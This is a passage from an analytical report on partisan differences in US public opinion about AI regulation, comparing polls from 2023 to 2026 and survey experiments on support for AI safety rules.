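| More concerned than excited, June 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats +1 |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI, 2024 | 70% | 54% | Republicans +16 |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI, February 2026 | 61% | 74% | Democrats +13 |
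| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, 2024 | 60% | 59% | Republicans +1 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, February 2026 | 53% | 65% | Democrats +12 |

All three gaps moved toward Democrats, by 14, 29 and 13 points. The one-point gap in 2025 is well within sampling error, but these movements are too large to dismiss as sampling error. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February sample of 5,119 adults. On climate change, the gap opened mostly because Democrats became more convinced. On AI, Republicans have also become less worried, so the change looks more like sorting in both parties.

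The government question mostly seems to measure trust in whoever holds power. Joe Biden was president in 2024 and Trump in 2026, so each party lost confidence when the other ran the government. Anderson and Bishop offer further evidence from a March 2025 survey of 3,605 adults, in which 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were 54 percent of Democrats and a third of Republicans. Democrats who trusted the European Union but not the United States had evidently not lost faith in regulation itself.

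In early 2026, Fox News found that 63 percent of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, about the same as in 2023. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that two-thirds of Americans had similar doubts. Democrats and independents shared these doubts, while Republicans were divided.

The answers to the question about companies are harder to explain by a change of president, because the president does not run OpenAI or Google. But technology executives had grown visibly close to Trump by 2026, and some voters may have judged the companies by those ties.

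### Shared unease and different demands

Most voters in both parties think AI is moving too quickly. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent of adults said so in an October AP-NORC poll. A few months earlier, a YouGov poll (2026) found a gap of only five points between the parties.

The gap is wider on what government should do. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey described in The Brighter Side's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8 percent said it had done too much. Even among people who expected AI's effects to be very positive, 43 percent wanted more regulation. Views of AI's danger also differed sharply by party in September, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are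 rising quickly* (2026).

| View, with date in 2026 | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, 29 May–1 June) | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 77% | 72% | 53% |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov, 18–21 September) | 53% | 45% | 29% |

Republicans were 24 points less likely than Democrats to want more regulation, but a majority of them still wanted it. The prediction is right if it means that Republican voters want rules less than Democrats do, but wrong if it means that they oppose rules. Some Republicans may have been reluctant to say that Trump's government had done too little, so their answers could overstate their opposition to new rules.

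More specific proposals have attracted wider support. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test for developers. Similarly, in the May poll by the Institute for Family Studies, majorities of both parties wanted the White House to vet AI systems. Voters also seem willing to accept some delay. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, eight in ten preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities in every group chose caution even though the question included the main argument against it, but Republicans were more likely than Democrats to favor moving fast.

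Republicans were ten points more likely than Democrats to be worried about AI in Monmouth's 2023 poll, but 24 points less likely in YouGov's September figures on serious risks. The gaps can't be compared precisely because Monmouth asked about extinction and YouGov asked about AI's risks in general. YouGov also started interviewing four days after Trump called the danger a hoax, which may have affected the answers, but a single poll isn't enough to tell how much of the gap already existed.

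### How much voters care

A Republican legislator can safely ignore what most Republican voters want if few of them will base their votes on it. Political scientists call the weight voters give an issue its salience, and there is less evidence on the salience of AI than on opinions about it. Balara (2026), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that 40 percent of registered voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37 percent thought it very urgent. But as the polls on data centers showed, voters can call an issue important without ranking it first.

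Public opinion has still had its clearest political effect on data centers. Newsweek cites a May 2026 Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data center in their own community. Voters can see a building site and an electricity bill, but few will ever see the results of a test for whether an AI model schemes. Rules on advanced models could therefore be popular in both parties for years without giving Republicans much reason to defy their leaders.

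### Experiments on what people support

Polls cannot easily show whether people respond to a policy or to the politicians behind it. In a conjoint experiment, researchers ask people to choose between two proposals with randomly varied features, then calculate how much each feature affects their choices. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. The proposals put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or to companies, and worked nationally or internationally.

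People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first, or about 56 percent to 44 percent in an evenly balanced set of choices. This effect was roughly four times as large as that of who held authority or at what level. Americans also preferred safety to innovation and government authority to company authority. Across the seven countries, people on the left and right did not differ in these preferences.

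This counts against the idea that conservatives naturally dislike AI safety rules, though the finding about ideology pools Americans with people in very different political systems. It provides little evidence about party cues, because none of the proposals came from a named party or leader. A conservative who prefers a safety-first plan in an anonymous survey might reject the same plan after learning that Democrats wrote it. The climate experiment by Merkley and Stecula suggests that this can happen. Testing for it on AI would require randomly varying the named sponsor of the same policy.

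*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* is less reassuring. It surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about what they think AI does, and to whom. Latent class analysis, a method that groups people by patterns in their answers, showed that a significant share saw AI as a threat that harms consumers and replaces workers' skills instead of complementing them. People's beliefs about who wins and loses from AI predicted whether they preferred policies that delay job losses or policies that help workers adapt. Those beliefs already divided voters along party lines, and the study concludes that politicians could easily exploit the division.

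The two studies can both be right. Lundgren and Tallberg asked how governments should regulate AI, while the backlash study was about who gains and loses from it, and people may agree about safety while disagreeing about jobs. If the backlash study is right, the parties could sort on AI quickly, because politicians would not have to change anyone's mind. As in Saunders's account of sorting, voters would only need to learn which party already shared their view of who gains and loses.
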